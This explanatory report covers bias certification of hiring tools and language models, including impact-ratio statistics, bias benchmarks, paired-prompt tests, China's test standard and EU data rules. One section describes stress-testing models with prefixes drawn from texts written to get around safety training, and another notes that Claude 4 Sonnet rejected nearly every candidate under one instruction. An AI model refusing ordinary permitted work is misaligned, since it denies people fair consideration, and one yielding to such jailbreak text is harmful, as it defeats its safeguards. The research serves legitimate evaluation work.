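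Writers sometimes misstate the rule's arithmetic. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a limit of 0.2 on the *difference* between selection rates. The hiring tool's difference is 0.10, so it would pass on that reading, but it fails the correct test, which uses the ratio. The ratio also depends on whether one counts acceptances or rejections. The tool rejects 75% of men and 85% of women, which gives a ratio of 0.88, well above the 0.8 threshold.

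The rule's legal standing is now uncertain. The Office of Legal Counsel concluded in June 2026 that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they contemplate liability for disparate effects regardless of the employer's likely intent. The opinion does not have the force of law, and employers can still be liable for disparate impact, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission plans to rescind its interpretive parts of the Guidelines, and its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027. The National Law Review reports that this would not change how other agencies apply the Guidelines. The federal government's personnel office has already removed them from its regulations, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal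 Hiring Regulations*. The Supreme Court is due to hear a disparate-impact case that may affect employment law, according to Law360's *Employment Authority*.

Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991, so withdrawing the Guidelines would not abolish it. But a ratio of 0.8 has no special mathematical or moral significance, so a certifier that adopts it should present and defend the figure as its own criterion.

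### How many applicants are enough?

Suppose a certifier tests a different tool on 250 applicants. The tool selects 100 of 200 men (50%) and 19 of 50 women (38%), an impact ratio of 0.76. That is below 0.8, but selecting one more woman would have raised the ratio to exactly 0.80.

Another 250 applicants would have produced another ratio. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 such tests. If the tool selects *a* of *n* women and *b* of *m* men, and the ratio is *R*, the interval is approximately:

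$$\exp\left(\ln R \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{a}-\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{b}-\frac{1}{m}}\right)$$

Here the interval runs from about 0.52 to 1.11, so the results are compatible with a tool that selects women at roughly half the rate of men and with one that slightly favours women. The certifier should call the test inconclusive and ask for more applicants. It should not just report that it found no significant difference, because readers may take that to mean there is none.

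With ten times as many applicants and the same selection rates, the interval narrows to about 0.67 to 0.86. Because the interval excludes 1, the certifier can now say that the tool selects women at a lower rate, but still not whether the true ratio is above or below 0.8. The tool therefore passes if the scheme refuses only tools shown to be below the mark, but fails if the scheme certifies only tools shown to be above it. The stricter rule suits certification better, because a certificate is a statement that the tool meets the criteria. The scheme should choose between the rules before anyone sees the results.

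Under the stricter rule, a tool can fail just because the sample is too small. A tool that selected 25 of the 50 women and 100 of the 200 men would have equal selection rates, but its interval would be 0.73 to 1.36, so it would fail. The criteria therefore need to state how many applicants from each group a test requires. That number depends on how close the tool's ratio is to 0.8. Showing that a ratio of 0.76 is below 0.8 would take about 11,000 men and 2,750 women. For the original hiring tool, 1,000 applicants are enough, because they give an interval of 0.46 to 0.78, which is entirely below 0.8.

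Ferrara and colleagues would drop the fixed threshold and ask only whether the gap is too large to attribute to chance. They use a standard significance test for large groups. When any of the four counts (selected and rejected, inside and outside the group) is below 30, they use a Bayesian method, which starts from a neutral assumption about the rates and updates it with the data. This prevents a certifier from treating 10 applicants like 10,000. But a significance test doesn't show whether a gap is large enough to matter. If a tool selected 50% of 100,000 men and 49% of 100,000 women, the test would detect the difference, though few people would refuse a certificate over it. Ferrara and colleagues regard detecting small gaps in large groups as an advantage, and for a researcher it is. A certifier also has to decide how large a gap matters, so it is better off comparing the whole interval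 with the pass mark.

### Small groups and combinations of groups

Separate results for sex and race can hide bias against black women, so a certifier has good reason to test combinations of attributes. But each added attribute multiplies the number of groups, leaving fewer applicants in each. The census data that Ferrara and colleagues used has two sexes, five racial categories and four age bands, which make 40 groups. A thousand applicants would give an average of 25 per group, and some groups would have only two or three.

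Ferrara and colleagues calculated when a group is too small for their test to detect a disadvantage. If a tool rejects 30% of all applicants, it must reject at least 6 members of a group of 10 before the test detects one. If it rejects 90%, as a tool for a popular job easily might, the smallest group in which the test can detect a disadvantage has 35 members, and the tool must reject all of them.

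Fixed thresholds give inconsistent results for such groups. Ferrara and colleagues randomly split the data on US criminal defendants into training and test sets 20 times and trained a model on each split. For one small group, the difference in rates exceeded a limit of 10 percentage points in roughly half of the splits, while the significance test gave the same result every time.

Testing many groups also produces false alarms. Forty tests at the usual 5% level will flag about two groups on average, even if the tool is unbiased. Webster made 18 comparisons for each model, so required a significance level of 0.0028 (0.05 divided by 18) for the main findings. This correction makes real bias against small groups even harder to detect. Another proposal multiplies each gap by the group's share of the population, which reduces the noise but also lets a tool treat a small group very badly.

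No statistical method can make up for having only eleven applicants from a group. A certifier can combine results from several employers, or test the system on invented applications that differ only in the group they suggest. Otherwise it should list the group on the certificate as untested, because leaving it out would let readers assume that the system had passed for that group. The same applies to applicants whose sex or race nobody recorded, a common problem in New York City's published audits.

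### Tools that give scores and leave the cut-off to the employer

Many hiring tools rank or score applicants without selecting anyone, so the impact ratio depends on how many applicants the employer selects from the list. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and the tool's top 20 are 15 men and 5 women, its top 200 are 125 men and 75 women, and its top 600 are 330 men and 270 women. The impact ratios are 0.33, 0.60 and 0.82. The same list therefore fails badly for an employer that interviews only a few applicants but passes for one that rejects only the weakest.

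A certifier could use one cut-off for all tools, such as the median score. That would make tools comparable but give little information about the top of the list, where most employers choose. It would be more useful to publish the ratio at several cut-offs and limit the certificate to the range in which the tool passes. An accurate certificate for this tool would be valid only for employers who interview more than half of their applicants, and few vendors will want a certificate with that limit.

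Ferrara's 2026 thesis describes a method that needs no cut-off. The auditor sees the applicants' details and the order in which the tool ranked them, but not the scoring formula. The auditor removes whatever the job-related details can explain from both the ranking and the protected characteristic, then tests whether the two are still associated. This can detect a tool that ranks women below men with the same qualifications. The result depends on which details the auditor counts as job-related. If employment gaps are on that list, the method will miss the bias that the hiring tool learned.

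### A lottery would pass

If an employer drew 200 names from a hat, the impact ratio would be close to 1 in any large test. Even the error rates would be equal, since the draw would pick about 20% of suitable and 20% of unsuitable applicants in both groups. Only predictive parity would catch it, because 25% of the selected men and 15% of the selected women would be suitable. (In a test with 200 men and 50 women, a draw that picked half of the applicants would fall below 0.8 for women roughly one time in ten, through luck alone.)

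An AI system can appear unbiased while failing to distinguish suitable candidates from unsuitable ones. In mid-2025 Webster asked 13 free versions of eight AI platforms to rate fictitious résumés from 1 to 100, as a busy hiring manager might. The standard version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, gave the finance and human resources résumés the same average ratings when Webster changed the name to suggest a different race or sex. Webster then tested the résumés against jobs they did not match. For a human resources post, Grok gave 92 to the human resources résumé, 92 to that of a call-centre manager applying for fraud work and 89 to a finance manager's. The standard version of ChatGPT gave the same three résumés 83, 61 and 24. Across all the pairings, the match between résumé and job explained 79% of the variation in ChatGPT's ratings and none in Grok's.

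The experiment was small, with three résumés and three jobs, and newer models have since replaced the ones in it. Grok's ratings also took some account of quality, since all 13 versions rated the strong, middling and weak candidates differently when each résumé went to the job it was written for. The argument does not depend on Grok, though, because any tool that gives nearly everyone the same score will pass a parity test, and the test cannot distinguish it from a tool that judges people well and fairly.

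Webster therefore wants audits to test competence as well as bias. This would be simple for the hiring tool, because the certifier already has the figures. The tool selects 80% of suitable applicants and 5% of unsuitable ones, while a lottery would select 20% of each. Requiring a minimum gap between the rates for suitable and unsuitable applicants would exclude tools that are fair only because they are useless. Consistency is also easy to check. Webster cites an audit by Rhea and colleagues, who found that the results of two commercial personality-prediction tools varied with irrelevant details such as the résumé's file format.

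In US law, the Guidelines require an employer to answer Burrows's question, whether a screening tool measures what the job requires, only after the tool has shown a disparate impact. An employer that selected applicants by lottery would never have to answer it. A certifier has no reason to follow this order, since a rejected applicant with the right experience has a grievance even if the tool was equally inaccurate for everyone.

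### Fixed marks, grades and disclosure

Once the certifier has a measure and a large enough sample, it must still decide how to use the result. A fixed pass mark is easy to understand and hard to bargain over. But if the mark is 0.80, a tool scoring 0.79 fails and one scoring 0.81 passes, although no ordinary sample could distinguish them, and the vendor of the second has no further reason to improve it.

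The Office of Legal Counsel raises the more serious objection that pressuring employers through selection rates will lead them to decide by race. It gives the example of the fire department in New Haven, Connecticut, where white firefighters did better than others on a promotion exam. The department could keep the results and risk a disparate-impact claim, or discard them and penalise the people who had passed. It discarded them, and the Supreme Court held in *Ricci v. DeStefano* that this broke the law. The office was writing about legal liability, but a vendor just below a pass mark faces a similar temptation and can act on it with one line of code. A certifier can guard against this by checking that the tool applies the same rule to every applicant, though it would have to look inside the tool to do so.

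A single pass mark also has to suit very different uses. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) describes an audit that resets an applicant's protected characteristics, and close stand-ins for them, to the values of the advantaged group, then scores the applicant again to see whether the decision changes. In one case a rejected applicant's score rose from 28.1 to 66.3, enough to advance. The audit uses a threshold to decide which decisions a human should review. Barach found that a threshold tuned on one set of data transferred poorly to another, and recommends setting it afresh for each deployment. This is thin support for a general rule, because Barach mentions the finding in one clause, without figures, the threshold applies to individual decisions rather than whole tools, and the data were census and criminal justice records. Pass marks are still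 likely to have the same problem, because an impact ratio depends on who applies and how many the employer selects.

Grades make the cutoff less abrupt than a single pass mark does, and they reward a vendor for improving from 0.81 to 0.95. But buyers may read meaning into differences that the data cannot support. Even with 2,500 applicants, the interval of 0.67 to 0.86 would span three grades if each were 0.1 wide. A scheme that uses grades should make them wider than the sampling error and ensure that the lowest grade does not disguise a failure.

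The third possibility is to publish the results without setting a pass mark, as New York City does. This makes sense where people disagree about the right measure, since each reader can apply their own, and it gives vendors no threshold to aim for. Ferrara and colleagues warn that auditors can pick the most flattering measure, and urge them to report everything they tested. Disclosure only helps if someone can read the figures, understand them and act on them, which applicants rarely can, though an employer's lawyer may be able to.

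A certifier could do both, refusing any tool that falls below a minimum and printing the measured ratio, with its interval, on the certificates of those that pass. Buyers would have a guarantee against the worst tools and a reason to prefer the better ones.

### Looking for a less discriminatory alternative

All of these pass marks are based on a tool's results. A certifier could instead ask whether the vendor could have built a less biased tool that did the job as well. The idea comes from the last step of a Title VII disparate-impact case. Even if the employer shows that its practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, the person suing can win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

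Suppose the vendor drops employment gaps from the hiring tool's data and retrains the model. The new version selects 110 men and 90 women, an impact ratio of 0.82, and 158 of the 200 are suitable, compared with 160 before. A criterion of this kind would count the original tool as deficient because the vendor could have reduced the disparity while selecting almost as many suitable people. A fixed mark ignores such alternatives, but under this criterion a tool with a ratio of 0.85 could fail if the vendor could easily have reached 0.95, and one at 0.75 could pass if a thorough search had found nothing better.

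The argument would be about those two missing suitable applicants. Someone has to decide how much accuracy a tool can lose and still count as "equally effective". The Office of Legal Counsel would decide this in the employer's favour, because it wants the person suing to give specific evidence that the alternative exists and would serve the employer's purpose equally well.

The office regards even race-neutral changes as intentional discrimination when their purpose is to alter the racial balance. That is hard to reconcile with a legal test under which employers are expected to adopt an alternative because its racial impact is smaller. In the United States, a vendor will want legal advice before searching for such an alternative.

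How often a search would succeed is uncertain. Webster cites a study by Kassir and colleagues of a commercial hiring platform that builds fairness into the training of its models. Across 60 models and about 400,000 candidates, the weighted average impact ratios were 0.93 for black compared with white candidates and 0.98 for women compared with men. The researchers are affiliated with the platform, so they had an interest in good figures. Barach's results, from census data used in place of hiring records, are less encouraging. The model's impact ratio for sex was 0.078, and reversing every decision that the protected characteristics had changed raised it only to 0.449, because education and working hours were also correlated with sex. A vendor that removes only the obvious proxies may therefore conclude too early that no alternative exists.

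The criterion would be more practical in a certification scheme than in court. A rejected applicant who sues has to prove that a better tool is possible, but can't retrain the model to show it. The vendor can retrain it in an afternoon, so a certifier could require a record of every version the vendor tried, with the impact ratio and accuracy of each and the reason for the final choice. The certifier would also need to train a few versions of its own, because a vendor that doesn't want to find a better version can search badly.

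## Testing language models for bias

A hiring tool does one job, so a certifier can test it by running applications through it and counting who gets an interview. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text in reply to whatever text it receives (the prompt). One company may use it to rank résumés and another to write bedtime stories. The model therefore has no set pool of applicants to test it with, and it often makes no decision that can be counted. The tester must choose the tasks, the wording of the prompts, the languages and the groups to compare, and any of these choices can change the result.

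The choice of prompts can determine whether a test finds a model biased. *Bring Your Own Prompts* (2024) compared the emotional tone of several models' replies to prompts that differed only in mentioning men or women. With most sets of prompts, the tone was almost identical. But with one set, designed to bring out stereotypes, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini gave clearly more positive replies to the prompts about men.

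### Question benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed method of scoring, which lets anyone compare models. The best-known one for bias is BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which Alicia Parrish and colleagues published in 2022. An item in its style describes a girl and a boy who have just joined a maths class and asks which of them is bad at maths. The possible answers are the girl, the boy and "can't be determined". The last answer is correct because nothing in the text settles the question. Another version of the item adds that the boy has failed every test, which makes "the boy" the correct answer and so detects models that choose "can't be determined" whatever the text says.

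On the ambiguous items, the bias score is the share of wrong answers multiplied by how strongly the definite answers lean towards the stereotype, measured from −1 to 1. If a model answers 900 of 1,000 items correctly and 80 of its 100 mistakes match the stereotype, the lean is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 and the score is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06.

Google used BBQ to test its PaLM 2 models, and Anthropic reported that Claude 2 did better on it than Claude 1. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, call such benchmarks "trick tests" because real users rarely ask a chatbot to guess whether an unspecified girl or boy is better at maths. Open-ended questions are closer to real use but harder to score. Existing tests can mark a model as biased when it has only acknowledged that a prejudice exists, according to *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025).

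### Do short tests predict realistic ones?

Lum and colleagues checked whether the model that looks least biased on short tests is also least biased on realistic tasks. In one short test, the model had to identify whom "he" or "she" refers to in a sentence about two people, such as a physician and a secretary. Another measured how likely the model was to continue "accountant is" with a male or a female word. The realistic tasks were to write a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have a given occupation, a profile of an imaginary user of a product, and a short text for people learning English. They used 40 occupations, half with mostly male workforces and half with mostly female ones, and had each model write 30 or 64 texts per task and occupation. They counted pronouns to determine whether each text was about a man or a woman.

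They calculated three measures, which can disagree completely about the same stories:

| What the model writes | Distance from parity | Skew towards men | Stereotyping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every character has the majority sex of the occupation | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Every character is a woman | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Half men and half women in every occupation | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased on all the short tests. On three realistic tasks, each scored with three measures, it was the least biased in two of the nine comparisons. A model picked at random would have been the least biased in three on average. Results for the four versions of Google's Flan-PaLM were similar.

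A certifier who relies on a short test needs evidence that it predicts bias in realistic tasks, and Lum and colleagues found none. Their study made only nine comparisons among three related models from 2023, so it can't prove that short tests are useless. Replacing BBQ with bedtime stories would not solve the problem, because the realistic tasks also agreed poorly with each other, and a model that passed on stories might still fail on language exercises.

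### Paired prompts

A tester can also write two prompts that differ only in a name, a pronoun or the name of a group, and compare the replies. The method comes from experiments in which researchers sent employers identical résumés under different names. In a medical version, both prompts describe the same symptoms and ask for a diagnosis, but the patient is male in one and female in the other. If the patient's sex is irrelevant to the illness, the diagnosis should be the same.

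The method's weakness is that language models sometimes change their answers for no good reason, which can look like serious bias. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) gave 919 medical questions to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. Swapping the patient's sex changed 14.9% of the answers, while rewording one sentence without altering its meaning changed 14.1%. The difference could be due to chance.

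Yang and colleagues compare every swap with a rewording that changes about as many words, because the amount of rewording can affect the answers. On one question about patient care, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the rewording grew from 5% to 60% of the text. When they reanalysed an earlier study that had reported effects of patients' sex and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, and none concerned sex. Rewording can slightly alter the meaning of a medical case, so this control may hide some real effects.

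Counting changed answers also does not show which way they changed. If a name change means that ten women lose an interview and ten others gain one, selection rates stay the same, although twenty applicants have received arbitrary decisions. A change can also shift a model's probabilities in one direction while changing few answers. Yang and colleagues asked Alibaba's Qwen3-32B whether short biographies described professors or nurses. Making the person female lowered the odds the model gave to "professor" by about 40%, but it changed very few answers, because the model usually gave one answer a probability close to 100%. Testers can detect such a shift only if they can see the probabilities behind the answers, which developers of closed models often withhold.

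### Hiring prompts with realistic detail

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks combined paired prompts with a more realistic task. They took real résumés from information technology workers, varied the names to suggest a black or white man or woman, and asked models whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination. In this simple form of the test, the warnings kept interview rates for black and white candidates within about two percentage points of each other in the four open models tested.

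Karvonen and Marks then added what an employer might plausibly include: the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. Mistral Small, a French model, went from a gap of 2 points to one of 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points with Meta's company description when they had to answer only yes or no. Asking the models to reason first removed the gap, but it returned with an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (For that condition an older Claude model took part, because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone.)

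All the gaps favoured black over white candidates and women over men. Removing the diversity language from Meta's description, an obvious possible cause, made little difference to the gaps.

A hiring audit that applies the four-fifths rule might not flag a gap of 9 percentage points between two groups' acceptance rates. Rates of 59% and 50% pass because the impact ratio, the lower rate divided by the higher, is 0.85, which is above the threshold of 0.8. The same gap fails at rates of 29% and 20%, where the ratio is 0.69.

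Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the name. Its reasoning never mentioned race or sex, so reading the explanations would not have revealed the bias. Deleting the names would not have eliminated it. When the researchers removed them and added membership of an alumni network, models favoured graduates of historically black Howard and Morehouse over those of Georgetown and Emory.

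Changing the model's internal calculations did work. The researchers located the patterns of activity that distinguished black from white and male from female candidates, and fixed them at a midpoint while the model ran. This brought every gap below 2.5 points and lowered scores on a general knowledge test by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. A vendor that rents a closed model from another company can't use this method.

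The study's prompts still lacked detailed job descriptions, and newer models have replaced the ones tested. The study shows that certification has to treat the prompt as part of the system. A certificate for "Claude in hiring" would be too broad to mean much, because an employer that pastes its own careers page into the prompt is using a combination of model and prompt that nobody has tested.

### Agents and everyday decisions

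Developers now sell agents, language models that carry out tasks such as booking travel or ordering goods, so testers have many more decisions to examine. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, looked for bias in everyday decisions. They took activities from a US government survey of how people spend their time and had GPT-5.4 turn each into a choice between two reasonable actions. The model then played 20 invented people from each group and made the choice for each of them.

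The researchers tried 804 combinations of an activity with race, gender identity or political ideology, and kept 506 cases in which the groups differed significantly. For example, 25% of the "very conservative" characters completed the census online, while everyone in the other political groups did. Non-binary characters often chose the more private option. In nearly half the cases, all 20 members of at least one group made the same choice, although the model had given them different personalities.

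The 63% figure does not measure how many everyday decisions are biased, partly because the researchers could have the model write another scenario, up to three times, when one showed no difference. With four attempts at the usual 5% significance level, chance alone could have produced about 150 cases. Most of the 506 are probably still real, because when the researchers repeated 306 of them on Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, the groups came out in a similar order more than 90% of the time. How often such differences affect real users is less clear, because a deployed agent has to infer who its user is instead of receiving an explicit role.

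A certifier could not test hundreds of situations for every model, so Alexander and colleagues asked 500 US adults which cases most deserved review. Participants who saw the same pair of cases agreed only 52.9% of the time, barely more than chance. Some objected to results that contradicted their own stereotypes. One doubted a case in which male characters called a child's caregiver more often than female characters did, saying that women are more attentive to children. Public opinion can suggest what to test, but it is an unreliable way to decide which differences are harmful.

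Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, would have experts choose the tests. They want a shared set of indirect tests, updated in numbered versions, and a public register of every model's results. They also propose a tax on bias. Their main argument for indirect tests is that models have learned to give the approved answer to direct questions while their decisions remain biased. They cite an experiment in which models read the same content in African American English and in standard American English. The models assigned speakers of African American English to lower-status jobs and sentenced them to death more often.

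That result is the opposite of the hiring experiment's, in which models favoured black candidates. Both can be true because the tasks and the signals of race were different. A single bias score for a model would average the two results and might be close to zero.

### Statistical certificates

Any benchmark covers a limited number of prompts, and a developer may have trained its model on them. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, instead certify a model's behaviour over a whole distribution of prompts, meaning a precise rule for generating them at random. Their procedure has four steps:

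1. The certifier writes a set of prompts that differ only in the group they mention, such as two requests to complete a sentence about a profession, one for a man and one for a woman.
2. It draws a random prefix and puts it in front of every prompt in the set. The prefixes are either meaningless strings or variations on texts that people have written to get around a model's safety training.
3. It sends the prompts to the model, and an automatic detector judges whether the replies treat the groups differently.
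4. It repeats this with 50 random prefixes and calculates a 95% confidence interval for the probability of an unbiased result.

If 45 of the 50 results are unbiased, the interval runs from 0.78 to 0.97. If all 50 are, the lower bound is the value of *p* for which a run of 50 successes would have a probability of only 2.5%:

$$p^{50}=0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=0.025^{1/50}\approx 0.93$$

Testing 50 samples cannot guarantee more than 93%, however good the model is. A guarantee of 99% would need about 370 samples with no biased results.

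The prefixes made a large difference. On sentences about professions, a small model from Mistral gave unbiased replies every time without a prefix. With mixtures of texts designed to defeat its safety training, its average interval was 0.22 to 0.42, compared with 0.80 to 0.96 for GPT-4 and 0.92 to 1.00 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models are now old, but the method also works on current ones because it only requires sending prompts and reading replies. *Lumos* (2025), a later framework, includes the same kind of bias test and also applies statistical certificates to privacy and medical questions.

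The guarantee covers only prompts that the chosen rule generates, such as prompts that begin with a string of random characters, which real prompts about job applicants rarely do. It also applies to each set of prompts separately, so about a dozen of 250 certificates could be wrong by chance. The bias detector is a more serious problem, because it agreed with human judges in only 76% of cases, and drawing more samples does not correct its errors. A refusal to answer also counts as unbiased.

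A certifier could make the method more useful by drawing prompts at random from an employer's own job advertisements, instructions and past résumés. The interval would then describe the employer's actual use of the model, but the certificate would be valid only for that employer.

### China's mandatory test

China tests chatbots for discrimination before the public can use them. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but according to the consultancy Tech Jack Solutions, services must meet its thresholds in the assessment they file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The standard is mainly for providers, who prepare the test questions and assess their own services, but outside testing firms and the authorities can use the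 same methods.

The standard lists 31 risks. Nine are types of discrimination: by ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, sex, age, occupation and health, plus a category for other types. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions, with 50 or more for each type of discrimination, and must update it every month. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random and check the answers by hand, then use automatic tools to check the answers to at least 1,000 questions. In both tests, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

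That single pass mark makes the discrimination test weak. If a bank of 2,000 questions has the minimum of 50 per type, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of each. A model could give discriminatory answers to all of the roughly 100 questions on sex, age, occupation and health and still reach 90% if it made no other mistakes. The average in the Indian Fairness Score hides bias in the same way. Setting a separate minimum score for each type would fix both problems.

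The standard's refusal test is better designed. A model could avoid discriminatory content by refusing to discuss women or disabled people, so testers also draw 300 questions that it should refuse and 300 that it should answer, some of them about sex, age and health. It must refuse at least 95% of the first set and at most 5% of the second. Chaudhary and colleagues' certificates don't include such a check.

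The test checks for discriminatory content but does not compare how the model treats different groups. A chatbot that ranked women's résumés below identical ones from men would pass if it used no discriminatory language. Discrimination was probably not the drafters' main concern. The list of risks begins with political ones, such as subverting state power and harming the national image. Providers must keep at least 200 keywords for detecting each risk in that first group, but only 100 for each type of discrimination.

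### Political neutrality

The US government also has political requirements for the models it buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets out two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first requires models to be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and the second requires them to be ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to write the principles into contracts. Vendors comply largely by supplying documents, such as their usage policy and a description of the model, and by giving users a way to report bad answers. Neither the order nor the guidance sets a standard test or a pass mark.

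Developers have written their own tests. In October 2025 OpenAI published one with about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics in five wordings each, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model graded the replies for faults such as presenting a political opinion as the chatbot's own or covering only one side. OpenAI reported about 30% less bias in its GPT-5 models than in their predecessors, and signs of bias in fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies. The second figure is a share of all replies, including those about recipes and computer code, so it is a poor measure of bias in political conversations.

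Anthropic's test, from November 2025, used 1,350 pairs of requests from opposite sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. One of its own Claude models judged whether both replies were equally helpful. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic was therefore assessing its own model alongside its competitors' models, but it published the prompts so that others could repeat the test.

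OpenAI and Anthropic measured different things. A chatbot that gave its opinion on abortion but wrote equally good essays for both sides would lose marks under OpenAI's method but could do well under Anthropic's.

Supporters of the federal rule say neutrality means that a developer should not bend the facts to suit its values. The order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. Critics reply that the order is itself partisan, because it calls diversity, equity and inclusion an ideological dogma and gives no example from the other side. Others doubt that neutrality is possible. Jillian Fisher and colleagues argued in 2025 that developers can only approximate it, using different methods in different situations.

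Definitions of bias based on even-handedness and accuracy conflict when one side of a dispute has better evidence. If a model is asked whether human activity is warming the climate, giving both answers equal space is even-handed but misleading. The accurate answer is yes, which some users will consider partisan. Testers have to decide which reply to score as unbiased.

Tests of group bias also require certifiers to choose a target. Nearly nine in ten American nurses are women. If a model writes a hundred bedtime stories about nurses, one certifier will want about 50 of the nurses to be men, to avoid teaching children a stereotype. Another will want about 12, to match the workforce, and might call the first certifier's target ideological. No scoring rule can satisfy both. Certifiers should therefore state the target on the certificate and publish the prompts, because a buyer can't tell from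 the word "unbiased" alone which target was used.

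## The data and access an assessor needs

Every test that compares groups needs a label for each person, such as "woman" or "black". Developers often lack these labels. A vendor may never have asked for them, an employer may keep them in a separate system, and data-protection law may restrict their use. The assessor then has to collect or estimate the labels. The assessor also has to decide how much of the vendor's material to demand.

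### Where the labels come from

Asking people is usually the most accurate method, but some don't answer. Suppose 150 of the hiring tool's 1,000 applicants leave the question about sex blank. If all 150 are women whom the tool rejected, the assessor will count 75 women selected out of 350, and the impact ratio will rise from 0.60 to 0.86. The assessor can't tell from the blanks whether this extreme case has happened, but can easily calculate the ratio under the worst assumption and publish it next to the main figure.

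Assessors can also infer labels. First names are a fair guide to sex. For race, a common method combines surname and address. For example, 30% of people with a given surname might be black and 70% white, and a black person might be four times as likely as a white person to live in a given neighbourhood. The odds that an applicant with that surname and address is black are then (0.3 / 0.7) × 4, or about 1.7 to 1, which is a probability of 63%. An assessor who records all such applicants as black will be wrong about more than a third of them.

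Random errors make a tool look fairer than it is, because they mix the groups together. With equal numbers of men and women and a share *e* of each mislabelled at random:

$$\text{measured gap}=(1-2e)\times\text{true gap}$$

If 10% of the labels are wrong, the hiring tool's selection rates appear to be 24% and 16%, and its impact ratio 0.67. If 30% are wrong, the rates appear to be 22% and 18%, and the tool passes the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 0.82. An assessor who knows the error rate *e* can reverse the calculation, but only if the errors are random. When labels are inferred from addresses, the errors aren't random, because they fall mostly on people who live where their group is rare. A tool that uses addresses may treat those people differently from the rest of their group, so the measured gap could be too large or too small.

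For photographs, somebody has to judge each person's skin type or sex by eye, or train a program to do it. Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025), in *Fairness is in the details*, tried both on 10,000 artificial faces and 1,500 photographs of celebrities. They were auditing the make-up of the image collections, not a system trained on them. Three people without specialist training sorted every face by the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six skin types. They could hardly tell types III and IV apart, so the researchers merged those two types. A program trained on some of these labels assigned the right type to 76% of the artificial faces, using labels for about an eighth of them, and to at most 65% of the celebrities. An existing program that classifies sex agreed with the annotators on 94% to 97% of faces, though the annotators had judged only whether each person looked like a man or a woman.

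The method needs between 100 and 1,000 annotations by hand, which is affordable for most audits. The researchers allowed for the program's mistakes by randomly altering labels in proportion to its error rate and repeating their statistical tests. This changed the outcome of 88 of the 126 tests that compared men with women, making 84 of them more lenient. Lafargue and colleagues accept this because too many false alarms might put people off using the tool. That is reasonable for a voluntary check, but in certification it would favour the developer whose labels were least accurate. A certifier should respond to label error by demanding more data before it passes a system.

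### The European rule on sensitive data

The EU's AI Act originally allowed developers of high-risk systems, which include hiring tools, to process sensitive data to find and correct bias. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* replaced that provision with Article 4a, which extended the permission to deployers and to developers of other AI systems. *Article 4a* covers the "special categories" of personal data defined in data-protection law, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not special categories, so the ordinary data-protection rules apply to them.

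The processing must be strictly necessary, and six conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical measures limit re-use and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, under documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
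- Its records explain why it needed these data.

Two of these conditions create difficulties for an outside assessor. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties means that a certifier can't take away a file of applicants' ethnic origins for testing. It could instead write the test, have the developer's staff run it under supervision and take away only the totals for each group. The duty to delete means that next year's retest may need new labels, even if the certifier would prefer to repeat the old test exactly.

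The regulation justifies the wider permission by the public interest in detecting discrimination, and gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits. It creates no duty to look for bias. *AI Omnibus analysis*, by the network of digital-rights groups EDRi (2026), lists sensitive data among the areas where the amendment weakens or complicates safeguards. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data-protection bodies had recommended in January that processing of such data remain strictly necessary and clearly limited. The final text keeps the test of strict necessity for everyone, but many more organisations can now apply it to themselves.

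### Outputs, documents and the model

With outputs alone, an assessor can calculate selection rates, which is enough to find the hiring tool's ratio of 0.6, and can submit pairs of applications that differ in one detail. Such pairs could also reveal that the tool marks down employment gaps, but only if the assessor thinks to vary them. Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, add that a company can dismiss any bias found by outside testing as an overlooked bug.

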